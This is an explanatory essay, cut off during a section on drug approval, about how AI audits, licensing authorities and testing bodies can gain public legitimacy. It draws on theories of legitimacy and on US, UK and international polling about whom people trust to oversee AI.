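# AI oversight and public distrust: how audits, licensing and testing bodies can earn credibility across political divides

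## What is an AI oversight institution, and what makes one legitimate?

An AI oversight institution is an outside body or legal procedure that checks AI developers. It may be an auditing firm, a licensing authority, a government laboratory that tests models, or a law that makes companies publish what they know. Most of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A handful of companies build them, very many people use them, and few outsiders can examine them closely. Developers run their own safety tests, but they also earn money from the products they test, which is the usual argument for an outside check.

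An outside check on AI companies does little good if the public doesn't believe its findings. In the United States, where much of the evidence comes from, many people distrust the companies, many distrust the government, and some distrust both. Whether any overseer could win acceptance across political divides, and from people who trust neither the companies nor the government, is therefore a practical question as well as a philosophical one.

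### Four forms of oversight

In a third-party audit, an outside body examines a company's system or practices, usually with the company's cooperation. Auditors see only what the company or the law lets them see, and a bad finding obliges the company to act only if a contract or statute requires it. Researchers sometimes conduct adversarial audits, without the company's consent or help. They lack inside access but don't have to accept the company's conditions.

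A licensing authority has more power because it can forbid a company to release a model until the company meets set conditions, much as medicines regulators do with new drugs. But it cannot bind developers outside its jurisdiction or make applicants disclose dangers they have not found.

Government testing bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, employ scientists to run experiments on models, often before release. Unless legislators give it the power, a testing body cannot demand access to a model or stop its release. A transparency mandate is a law that requires companies to publish or report specified information, such as their safety plans or serious accidents. It does not require them to act more safely, and someone still has to read what they disclose.

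Real institutions mix these powers. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) describes a draft of the European Union's AI Act under which developers either check their own conformity with the rules or submit to outside auditors. An audit can therefore become a condition of selling the product. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts on its platforms, also mixes powers. *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, a Just Security article by one of the board's founding members, offers the board as a blueprint for AI. Meta is bound by the board's rulings on individual cases but not by its wider recommendations, and the company is still the only contributor to the trust that funds the board.

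### The right to decide, and the belief in it

Philosophers who ask whether an authority is legitimate want to know whether it has the right to rule, while social scientists usually want to know whether people believe it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes both traditions. For John Locke, the right to rule depended on the consent of the governed. Joseph Raz, a twentieth-century legal philosopher, argued that an authority has a rightful claim on people if they act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by deciding alone. A competent AI testing body fits Raz's account easily, since hardly anyone can judge for themselves whether a model could help somebody build a weapon. On Locke's account, it would also need the consent of the people under its authority.

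The sociologist Max Weber studied why people believe an authority is legitimate and set aside whether they are right to. People accept an authority, he thought, because it has existed for a long time, because they have faith in its leaders, or because they trust its legality. A three-year-old AI regulator has no tradition behind it and seldom has a leader who inspires that kind of faith, so it has to rely mostly on legality.

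Perceived legitimacy, in this tradition, is the belief that a body has the right to decide and that even people who dislike its decisions should accept them. This belief may not match whether the body actually has that right. The public may think a well-run licensing authority with a sound legal basis is a fraud, and a negligent authority may be popular. The political theorist David Beetham tried to connect public belief with the actual right to decide by arguing that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, not merely when people believe it is legitimate.

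Even a well-designed institution needs people to believe in it, partly because belief affects compliance. Weber held that faith in an order produces steadier behaviour than self-interest or habit does, and a company that obeys a regulator only from fear of fines has a motive to look for gaps whenever inspection slackens. Belief also affects survival, because the next government can easily attack an agency that half the country thinks serves the other side. Finally, belief determines whether people heed a warning. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, recalled parents in Britain and Germany who rejected sound medical advice and refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because they wrongly thought it riskier than measles. A testing body that found a dangerous capability in a model would have the same trouble with any audience that thought it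 spoke for industry or government.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude people hold towards a person or body, and trustworthiness is whether that person or body deserves it. O'Neill complained that public debate focuses on trust and neglects trustworthiness, partly because trust is much easier to measure. In 2007, Ipsos MORI found that 90% of people in Britain generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% trusted journalists. Respondents need no evidence to give such answers, which concern whole professions and don't help a patient decide whether to trust a particular doctor. Trustworthiness is hard to measure because untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness.

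O'Neill therefore rejected the aim of raising trust, saying in a later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, that "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust is the proper aim." Clients of the fraudulent financier Bernard Madoff, for example, trusted him too much. By the same reasoning, distrust of an AI overseer can be correct. Someone who doubts an auditor because the audited company pays it, and who has seen no evidence that its findings are independent of that payment, is judging sensibly. A publicity campaign that removed the doubt without changing the audit would leave that person worse off.

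According to O'Neill, an audit can give the people under examination a reason to behave well, since a bad report hurts them, and give everyone else evidence for deciding whom to rely on. She argued that many systems of accountability fail at the second task even when they manage the first. Her example is the medical consent form, which protects the hospital from liability but which patients often cannot understand. She also noted that pollsters generally recorded falling trust over two or three decades of increasingly strict accountability. This is limited evidence against stricter accountability, because governments often impose new checks after a scandal, and scandals themselves lower trust. Like the consent form, several hundred pages of test results on a model give a layperson very little to judge by.

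O'Neill went on to call the empirical study of trust largely a distraction. That is fair for an individual deciding whom to believe, but less so for anyone designing an institution, because an undeserved bad reputation can make a good institution fail, as the vaccine case shows.

### Who had a say, how it was done, and whether it worked

Political scientists usually trace legitimacy to three sources. Input legitimacy comes from citizens' participation and from governments that respond to them. Output legitimacy comes from results. Throughput legitimacy comes from the quality of the process between the two, which Schmidt and Wood (2019) assess in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* by its accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness. A licensing authority for AI would gain input legitimacy if an elected legislature created it after real public debate, throughput legitimacy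 if it heard all sides and published the reasons for its decisions, and output legitimacy if it kept dangerous models off the market without blocking useful ones.

Scholars have often assumed that input and output can substitute for each other, so that good results excuse limited participation, and voters who approved a policy forgive its failures. Schmidt and Wood hold that throughput, the quality of the procedure, works differently. A careful procedure cannot make up for bad results or for excluding the public, but a secretive or careless one can discredit both the results and the public's participation. They were writing about the European Union, where voters are far removed from the officials who decide and results take years to appear. They think process is indispensable under those conditions, which AI oversight shares. When a testing body prevents a disaster, few people can tell that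 it would otherwise have happened, so the public has little except the procedure to judge by.

The criteria can also conflict. Schmidt and Wood warn that a process may include too many participants of one kind, such as businesses. In AI, the people with the most relevant knowledge tend to work for the developers, so an open invitation to comment can lead to capture, where an overseer comes to favour the interests of those it oversees.

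Analysts apply the throughput standard. The public's version of it is procedural fairness, which is how fair people think the decision-making process was, apart from the decision itself. Procedural fairness matters most with decision losers, the people whose preferred outcome the body rejected. Experimenters can measure how much a fair procedure increases their willingness to accept the decision.

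### Support that outlasts an unwelcome ruling

People accept losing more easily when they want to keep the institution that ruled against them. Political scientists, following David Easton, call this loyalty diffuse support, and distinguish it from specific support, which is approval of the institution's recent actions. Researchers measure diffuse support for the US Supreme Court by asking, for instance, whether it might be better to do away with the court if it began making many decisions that most people disagreed with. In *Supremely Polarizing*, Davis and Hitt (2026) compare this loyalty to that of sports fans, who tolerate a lot of losing, but not endless losing or rules that seem rigged.

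For decades the court was an encouraging example, because Republicans and Democrats alike supported its authority. Even *Bush v. Gore*, which settled the 2000 presidential election, did limited damage to that support. Davis and Hitt find that Republicans now consistently show more diffuse support than Democrats. Their explanation is that scattered defeats don't weaken loyalty, but when the majority tilts one way for years and prominent rulings keep favouring one party, annoyance at particular decisions grows into doubt about the institution.

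Institutions that lose public support regain it slowly, if at all. In 2022 the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, which had protected abortion rights for almost half a century. *Do the Effects of Unpopular Supreme Court Rulings Linger?* (2025) used a 2023 national survey and found that the court's loss of legitimacy had persisted, with some indication that people's attachment to democratic values was rebuilding that legitimacy. Davis and Hitt nevertheless judge that the court still has enough support to probably hold off reforms such as term limits or extra justices.

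AI overseers are far less established than the court, which has two centuries of history and is taught in civics classes. Most people have probably never heard of the bodies that test AI models. People who seem to consent to these bodies may just be indifferent, and indifferent people will not defend an agency that a new government wants to close.

### Building on distrust

A body that lacks public loyalty might still earn reliance by assuming that its own members could misbehave. In *Trust, distrust and the paradox of democracy*, the Polish sociologist Piotr Sztompka argued that democracies create trust because they build distrust into their institutions. Voters can remove officeholders, courts can overrule them, and no branch holds all the power. Citizens can rely on strangers in office because someone else can catch those who cheat. Sztompka also described a second paradox, that these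 safeguards do the most for trust when people use them sparingly and only for serious breaches.

Laux applied the idea to AI, and proposed six principles for designing oversight:

- Justification: whoever sets up the oversight explains why it should work, preferably with tests of how well the overseers perform.
- Periodical mandates: auditors rotate, so that none has to please a developer to get the next contract.
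- Collective decisions: several people decide together, for the reason that twelve jurors are harder to corrupt than one.
- Limited competence, in the sense of limited powers: no overseer has the whole field to itself, and others with comparable skill can check it.
- Justiciability and accountability: people whom a decision harms can complain, appeal or go to court.
- Transparency: overseers publish how they work and how well they do, in terms that laypeople can absorb.

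Laux acknowledges that rotation loses experience, that groups sometimes amplify their members' errors, and that limiting a skilled body may leave the decision to a less skilled one. Laux thinks the principles guard against bad motives more reliably than against incompetence. They also apply primarily to public institutions, and Laux did not test whether the public notices them.

The argument also does not imply that citizens' distrust is good in itself. *Rethinking political distrust* distinguishes the suspicion that the liberal tradition builds into institutions, which theorists consider healthy, from the distrust that citizens of established democracies now feel towards their governments, which endangers democratic politics.

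Some survey evidence suggests that distrustful people want safeguards. In *Distrust in Leaders, Faith in Rules*, Goldberg, Norton and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,533 American adults in December 2025. About 34% of those relatively low in pessimism about politicians strongly agreed that political rules should make people feel protected even when the other party is in power, compared with just over half of the highly pessimistic. The difference was similar in both parties. This is a correlation from a single survey about party power, not AI, and Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge that people may want such checks mainly when the other side governs.

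In the same survey, the share of conservatives who thought the federal government had too much influence over banking and finance rose from roughly 41% at low pessimism to 75% at high pessimism. Among liberals it rose from 45% to 55%, a change that could be due to chance. A distrustful conservative might therefore welcome an AI licensing authority as a restraint on powerful people, or reject it as one more federal agency with too much power.

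### Distrust of one side and distrust of everyone

Some people distrust whatever the other party controls, and regain confidence when their own party returns to power. Gallup found that Republicans' trust in the executive branch rose by 83 percentage points in the year to September 2025. Others distrust the establishment whoever runs it. In *American Politics in Two Dimensions*, Uscinski, Enders and colleagues analysed two national surveys from 2019 and 2020 that measured conspiracy thinking, populism and the belief that politics is a battle between good and evil. These attitudes formed a dimension separate from party and ideology. They were associated with support for politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders, but not with support for Joe Biden.

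The two kinds of distrust can grow at the same time. Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* puts average confidence in 14 institutions at 27%, with partisan gaps at a record high. Shin (2026), in *Party, Place, and Pocketbooks*, finds that trust in particular institutions also varies with where Americans live and how secure their finances are. Uscinski and colleagues think a leader can combine the two kinds of distrust by bringing anti-establishment feeling into a party coalition, though they call their evidence for this only suggestive.

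An overseer that reassures people who distrust the other party may do nothing for people who distrust institutions in general. A board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats addresses a partisan's fear that the other side will control it. Someone who believes both parties belong to the same corrupt arrangement will see a board of insiders. Some general distrust is a response to injustice rather than a product of conspiracy thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the philosopher Tommie Shelby's point that oppressed minorities often deny the legitimacy of political institutions because they rightly see the social order as unjust. They have little reason to change their minds until the institutions treat them better.

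## Whom do people trust to oversee AI?

In 2024, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to distrust the US government to regulate AI, but by 2026 the reverse was true. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, asked the same question in August 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and in February 2026, under Donald Trump. The share with little or no confidence in the government fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats, according to Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*. Each group includes independents who lean towards that party.

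People seem to trust the government to regulate AI when their own party runs it. Pew Research Center's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* found that in most of the 25 countries it covers, supporters of the governing party were more likely than other people to trust their country to regulate AI effectively.

Party control explains only part of the American distrust, though. More than half of Democrats lacked confidence in the government even when Biden ran it, and most Republicans still lacked it a year into Trump's second term. Democrats' confidence also changed more than twice as much as Republicans', perhaps because Democrats disliked the new government's policy as well as the new president. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development for fear that China would gain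 an advantage. One survey before the change of president and one after can't separate the effect of policy from the effect of who is president.

Democrats had also grown more concerned about AI itself. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, found that the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in June 2025, so most of the rise came while their own party held the White House. Views of AI companies also diverged by party, although no election had changed who ran the companies. In 2024, about six in ten people in each party doubted that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. By 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans doubted it.

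Americans' views of the European Union are even harder to explain by which party holds office, since neither party governs the EU. Anderson and Bishop report that in March 2025, 54% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, while only 36% of Democrats trusted their own country to do so. People seem to trust whichever authority they associate with their own political camp, and Europeans do much the same. In Germany, 43% of supporters of the right-wing populist party Alternative for Germany trusted the EU on AI, compared with 78% of other Germans, according to Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*. Supporters of right-wing populist parties across Europe generally trusted the United States more than their compatriots did. An international AI regulator would probably have partisan supporters and opponents from the start.

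Americans are still less divided by party over AI than over most issues. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, which asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost the 2024 election, would have handled various issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. That 65-point gap was the narrowest on any issue in the survey. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from late September 2026, in which 39% said neither party could be trusted to do a good job of handling AI, 23% trusted the Democrats more, and 21% trusted the Republicans more.

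### Wide support for outside checks

Large majorities in both parties want someone other than the companies to check AI systems. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults published on September 30, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed this. The poll also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

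The polling firm Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults between June 18 and 29, 2026. In its *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 89% agreed that companies should have to submit their most powerful models to independent third parties for review, including 91% of Democrats and 87% of Republicans. Overall, 89% also wanted companies to publish their safety test results, and 81% thought the government should have the power to block the release of a system found to pose a risk, again with almost no difference between the parties.

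Sponsors may influence poll results through the questions they choose. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes from Navigator Research, a progressive polling project that also advises on political messages. It found in October that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, including 61% of Republicans. The nonpartisan Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 53% of Republicans. The questions differ, but the totals are similar, so Navigator's politics probably did not create the majority.

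A more serious weakness is that respondents can agree with these statements without weighing any tradeoff. Few people will tell a pollster that they oppose independence or safety. Quinnipiac's question is better than most because it includes a drawback, slower development, but it leaves out the possibility that a foreign rival might take the lead. The pollsters also didn't name an overseer in any of these questions or ask people whether they would accept a finding they disliked.

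### How the wording picks the winner

Polls give sharply different results on who should oversee AI. When Verasight asked who should have the final say if the US government and AI companies disagree about AI safety, 49% chose the government and 15% chose the companies. Democrats (53%) and Republicans (52%) chose the government at nearly equal rates. Yet four months earlier, 74% of Democrats had told Pew that they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI. These results are compatible, because someone who distrusts both sides may still prefer the government because voters can remove it.

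Verasight also asked whom people trusted more to judge the safety of AI models, the government or Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and was then in a public dispute with the government. Thirty percent chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic. Verasight's summary that Americans trust the government twice as much is accurate, but 56% sided with neither.

On a longer menu the government loses its lead. Navigator Research asked people to pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI:

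- 48% chose independent experts outside the government and the AI industry.
- 33% chose a new federal agency for AI, similar to the Food and Drug Administration, which licenses medicines.
- 21% chose AI companies.
- 21% chose an international organisation, such as one run by the United Nations.
- 17% trusted nobody on the list.

Independent experts clearly came first, but more than half of the respondents left them out, even with three choices. The 33% does not measure trust in the present government, because people who picture an agency like the Food and Drug Administration may not be thinking of the president or Congress.

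A third group, companies, comes out ahead when people rate their confidence in each institution separately. In February 2026 Pew asked 5,119 adults to do this on a scale from "a great deal" of confidence to "none". *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 33% had at least some confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, while 25% had at least some confidence in the US government to regulate it effectively. Companies therefore led the government by eight points, although they trailed it by 34 in Verasight's forced choice. But the tasks were different, and a person may think a company competent to build AI carefully and still not want it to settle disputes about its own products.

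Small changes of wording matter too. In March 2025 Pew asked about trust in "the U.S." to regulate AI, and 38% of Republicans had little or none. In February 2026 it asked about confidence in "the U.S. government", and 61% of Republicans had little or none, although Trump was president both times. Opinions may have changed in between, and the answer scales differed. Still, "the U.S." can make people think of their country rather than its government, which many Republicans have distrusted for decades.

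Naming the politician behind a policy can also change how many people support it. Verasight asked respondents about a proposal to make AI companies transfer half their stock to a publicly owned fund, and told a randomly chosen group that it came from Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent. Among Republicans, 59% supported the proposal without his name and 48% supported it with his name. The proposal concerns ownership rather than oversight, and the Republican groups were small, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But this is one of the few randomised comparisons in these polls, and it suggests that agreement across parties may shrink once people associate a policy with a particular politician.

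### "None of the above"

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, surveyed 2,000 adults in March and April 2025 and found strong support for AI oversight but little agreement on who should provide it. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, report that 78% rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI systems at six or more out of ten, and 48% gave it a ten. When asked about these systems, "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?", respondents most often chose "none of the above". The other options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership and "no oversight necessary".

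Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as a way of expressing no opinion or declining to answer, so they emphasise that more than half of those who chose an arrangement favoured one of the two kinds of partnership. Some of their results fit this reading. People who cared more about American leadership in AI were more likely to pick a named arrangement over "none of the above", as one would expect if uninterested people were choosing the latter. People in households earning $50,000 or more were also more likely to pick one of the partnerships over that option. But the income pattern is as consistent with distrust as with indifference, because lower-income people may have more reason to distrust institutions. Shin's finding that trust varies with financial security makes that plausible here.

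The RAND survey offered no "not sure" option, so people without an opinion had no separate answer from people who trusted nobody. Pew did offer one, and only 7% chose it when rating the government and 6% when rating companies. The RAND question probably left more people undecided, because choosing the best of several arrangements is harder than rating one institution. Still, it seems unlikely that almost everyone who answered "none of the above" was undecided, given that the question asked whom they would trust.

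Others may have objected to the list. RAND's earlier question about monitoring mentioned a non-profit organisation as a possible overseer, but the later question listed no non-profit and no body of independent experts. The later question was also about who should "manage and operate" AI systems, rather than who should check them. A respondent who wanted companies to run the systems and outsiders to inspect them had no obvious answer. The result is weak evidence for any particular overseer, including the partnerships that Sargent and colleagues recommend to policymakers. A later survey could be much more informative if it offered "I don't trust any of these" and "I haven't decided" as separate answers.

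### Experts without a record

Navigator's respondents who chose independent experts may have pictured quite different groups, such as university scientists, a non-profit laboratory or a panel of former AI company engineers. The question specified only where the experts did not work. It didn't specify who would appoint or pay them, or whether companies would have to obey them. The most likely funders of such a body are governments, companies and philanthropists, each of which some of the public distrusts.

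Respondents can also hold a real institution's record against it, including dangers it missed, consulting fees its experts accepted and rulings against products people like, whereas a hypothetical panel of experts has no record. Independence can lapse as well, as it did at the US government's own testing body. Navigator's 48% therefore probably overstates how much people would trust an actual panel. It does show that many people want an alternative to government and industry, but a named body would have to earn their support after they had learned who sat on it and what it had decided.

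The same goes for the "independent third parties" in Verasight's question and the "independent safety standards" in Quinnipiac's. O'Neill's complaint about general questions on trust applies even more strongly when respondents have to imagine the bodies they are being asked about.

### Britain and other countries

British polling shows a similar wish for independent oversight and similar suspicion of those who would set it up. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025) reports on a survey of UK residents carried out with the Alan Turing Institute. Asked who should be most responsible for ensuring that AI is used safely, 58% chose an independent regulator and 58% chose the companies developing AI (respondents could select more than one answer). People aged 18 to 44 leaned towards the companies and those over 55 towards a regulator. People often want to hold someone responsible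 because they expect that person to cut corners, so respondents who chose the companies do not necessarily trust them.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports a survey of 3,513 people. In it, 88% thought it important for the government or regulators, and not just private companies, to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. Half did not feel that decisions about AI represented their views and values, while 27% felt that they did. 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier, though the make-up of the sample changed between the two surveys.

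The institute polled another 1,928 UK adults in late 2025. Parker (2025), in *Great (public) expectations*, reports that 89% thought independent regulation of AI was important. But 84% were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs before the public's, and 51% did not trust large technology companies to act in the public interest. A British regulator would therefore have to persuade people that it was independent of both the industry and the ministers who created it. The institute has no party affiliation but campaigns for binding AI law, and Parker, an associate director there, uses the poll to argue for it. Some questions were statements to agree or disagree with, a format that tends to inflate agreement.

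NatCen, a social research organisation, has found that political values also influence British views of AI, though people widely agree that effective regulation is needed. GovAI, an AI policy research centre, reviewed existing surveys more broadly in *What does the public think about AI* and concluded that people support careful management of AI but often have only low to middling trust in companies or governments to provide it.

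People's trust in their own country to regulate AI varies widely around the world. Pew's 2025 study, which included more than 28,000 people outside the United States, found that a median of 55% trusted their country to do so effectively, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). The figures ranged from 89% in India to 22% in Greece. The United States was below the median, at 44%.

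For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) ran an experiment in December 2025 in which 14,239 people in seven countries chose between pairs of hypothetical regulatory proposals. The proposals varied at random in whether they favoured safety or innovation, put the government or technology firms in charge, and operated nationally or internationally. This design let the researchers calculate how much each feature affected people's choices while avoiding some of the problems of asking about it directly.

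Proposals that favoured safety were 12 percentage points more likely to win than those that favoured innovation. Safety mattered about four times as much as either of the other factors, so who was in charge made a difference of only about three points. People in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred government authority. Brazilians leaned slightly towards self-regulation by firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people look to private alternatives where the state is less able to govern complex technology. Left-right ideology did not affect the results, which appears to contradict the partisan gaps Pew found. The results probably differ because the proposals mentioned "government" in the abstract, whereas Pew asked Americans about a government run by Trump or Biden.

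The experiment also casts doubt on the popularity of international oversight in the United States. Americans showed no clear preference between national and international regulation, although a multinational partnership was among the leading arrangements in RAND's survey. In Navigator's poll, only 21% chose a UN-style organisation, even though each respondent had three choices. The wording may explain some of the difference, since "partnership" sounds friendlier than "United Nations" and does not suggest that anyone would overrule the American government.

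### How many people trust no overseer?

Pollsters rarely publish the share of people who distrust every possible overseer, but published figures give a range for those who distrust both government and companies. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. The two shares add up to 126%, so at least 26% of adults must have doubted both, and at most 59% could have. If the two attitudes were unrelated, the overlap would be about 40%. It is probably higher, because people who distrust one institution tend to distrust others, and Democrats were more doubtful than Republicans about both government and companies.

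*Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports an October survey of 2,980 Americans about the development of data centres, the buildings that house AI computers. Some 71% did not trust big technology companies at all to do what was best for society, and 59% distrusted the national government on the issue, so at least 30% must have distrusted both. These answers may not apply to safety testing, because data centres provoke local disputes over land and electricity.

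Fewer people reject every overseer when a survey lists independent experts as an option. The best single figure is Navigator's 17%. In RAND's survey, at least about a fifth of respondents must have chosen "none of the above", since it drew more answers than either of the two partnerships, which together took more than half of the remaining answers. But RAND's figure includes the undecided, and its list had no independent experts. A fair estimate is that about one American adult in six trusts no overseer at all. The true share could easily be one in ten, if some of Navigator's 17% were uninterested, or one in four, if some of those who named a "most trusted" body were choosing the least bad.

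Comparing that estimate with Pew's figures points to a second group, who doubt both the government and the companies but would give somebody else a chance. This group probably includes about a quarter of American adults, though the surveys are also consistent with a figure as low as a tenth. They are the people an independent overseer is most likely to win over, and also the most likely to ask who pays it.

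## Will people accept a licensing decision that goes against them?

When people tell pollsters that the government should be able to block a dangerous AI model, they seldom have a particular model in mind. But a licensing authority would rule on specific products that people use at work, invest in or fear, and every ruling would disappoint somebody. Psychologists and political scientists have long studied how people respond to decisions that go against them, mostly in courts, policing and local politics. A case involving AI arose in June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models.

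### How a licence would work

No American statute requires a licence to release an AI model. A law modelled on drug approval would probably involve five steps:

1. A developer applies before release if its model passes a threshold set in the law, such as the amount of computation used in training.
2. The developer submits evidence, including its own test results and a description of its safeguards. Government scientists repeat the most important tests.
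3. The authority compares the evidence with a published standard. It grants the licence, refuses it, or attaches conditions, such as release to vetted customers only.
4. The authority publishes its reasons, leaving out details that would help an attacker.
5. A developer that loses can appeal to a tribunal or a court. The law might also let outside groups appeal against a grant.

The authority would also need the power to suspend a licence, because users find new abilities in a model and new ways around its safeguards after its release.

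The standard in the third step is the hardest part to write. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, defines an acceptable level of safety, though it would not create a general licence. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), precautions are adequate if "a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk". Scientists can measure how often a safeguard fails, but they have no special authority on how many failures a useful product is worth. People who weigh the benefits and risks differently will object to the ruling however good the science is.

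An auditor can avoid much of this conflict, because the product usually stays on sale whatever the report concludes. A licensing authority has to decide against either the developer, its investors and its would-be customers, or the people who think the model unsafe, who may have no right of appeal. Wrongly approving a model is also more visible than wrongly refusing one, because a harmful model will make the news, while nobody can point to the benefits of a model that was never released.

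### What a fair procedure can do

The American psychologist Tom Tyler argued that people judge authorities largely by how they make decisions, and accept unwelcome ones more readily when the process seems fair. Four things matter most in Tyler's account: a chance to put one's case before the decision (voice), consistent rules applied to facts (neutrality), respectful treatment, and trust in the authority's motives.

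For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents about the police and courts, and about half of them again a year later. People who thought the procedures were fair were more likely to regard these authorities as legitimate, and people who regarded them as legitimate reported obeying the law more. Perceived fairness predicted views of legitimacy better than whether people had got what they wanted. But this was a survey, and someone who won a case may call the judge fair because of the verdict.

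In a 1990 experiment, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley had students work towards a goal that the experimenter set. Some students could comment before the goal was set, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but even those who spoke too late to change anything thought it fairer than those who never spoke did. People evidently value a hearing for its own sake. An authority could exploit this by holding consultations it plans to ignore, though people who notice will have good reason to distrust its motives.

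Field trials have had mixed results. In Queensland, Australia, police followed a script based on Tyler's four elements at randomly chosen roadside breath-testing operations, and drivers left with a better opinion of the police. When researchers tried a similar script in Scotland, drivers who heard it were, if anything, less satisfied than those stopped in the usual way.

Under Tyler's theory, an AI licensing authority should hear objectors before it decides, apply one published standard to every developer, answer the losing side's arguments and disclose its officials' interests. But most of the evidence comes from people who met a police officer or a judge, and hardly anyone will ever meet an AI regulator. The public would learn about a hearing from journalists and politicians, some of whom would have reasons to call it a sham.

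### How much the outcome matters

The main challenge to Tyler comes from *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019), by Peter Esaiasson and colleagues in Sweden. They ran many experiments, some with written scenarios and some with real decisions, to compare the effect of the procedure with the effect of getting the outcome one wanted. Fair procedures did increase acceptance, as Tyler would predict, but the outcome had a far stronger effect. The outcome also affected how fair people thought the procedure was, so surveys that only ask about fairness probably overstate the effect of procedure.

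This suggests that hearings and published reasons won't reconcile most losers to a refusal. It weakens the case for fair procedure less than it first seems to, because any ruling that pleases one side displeases the other, so a licensing authority can't use the outcome to win people over. The useful comparison is between losers who had a fair hearing and losers who did not, and the older evidence on that is fairly encouraging. Joel Brockner and Batia Wiesenfeld reviewed 45 samples in 1996, many of them from workplaces, and found that procedure tends to matter more when the outcome is bad.

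An authority can therefore realistically expect a fair procedure to win over a minority of those it rules against, and to make the others' complaints harder to spread. Even that modest gain would be worthwhile, because the authority would start without the public loyalty that has helped the US Supreme Court through unpopular rulings.

### The suspicion that licences protect big companies

Some people would reject a licensing authority however it conducted its hearings, because they think its real purpose is to keep out competitors. The economist George Stigler made the classic case for this suspicion in 1971, arguing that industries often seek regulation and shape it to their own benefit. His argument has some force for AI. Preparing an application costs a start-up about as much as it costs a large company, which can spread the expense over far more customers. The authority would also hire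 much of its staff from the large companies, which adds to the risk of capture. Leaders of these companies have themselves asked for licensing, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who proposed a licensing agency to the US Senate in 2023.

Large companies can also influence the standard before any authority exists. After its dispute with the government, Anthropic announced that it was drafting a common scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would rate the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how little effort an attack takes and how easily others could find the technique. These are sensible criteria, and Anthropic invited other developers to join. But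 if the government adopted the scale to decide whether a model could be released, the biggest sellers would have written the test.

The usual reply is to exempt small companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer needs an annual independent audit only if it has revenues above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Continuous outside assessment starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Ball (2025) and a co-author similarly wanted rules to apply to large developers rather than to individual models, in a paper written before Ball joined the White House science office.

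Thresholds address the complaint about cost well, but they don't stop regulators from depending on the industry for knowledge and future jobs. They would also let a small company release a dangerous model if it found a cheap way to build one. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes voluntary certification instead, by private bodies that the government authorises and oversees. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models, and nobody could veto a release. But someone injured through such misuse might lose the right to sue the developer, so this scheme would also have decision losers, and they would have had no say in the arrangement.

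### Lessons from drug approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the licensing body that people most often propose as a model for AI. A drug company submits its trial data, and the agency's own scientists analyse them. For difficult cases, the agency can convene a panel of outside experts, who question the company and the agency in public, hear from patients and hold an advisory vote. When the FDA approves a new drug, it publishes its scientists' reviews, including their disagreements, but it kept most of its rejection letters confidential until 2025.

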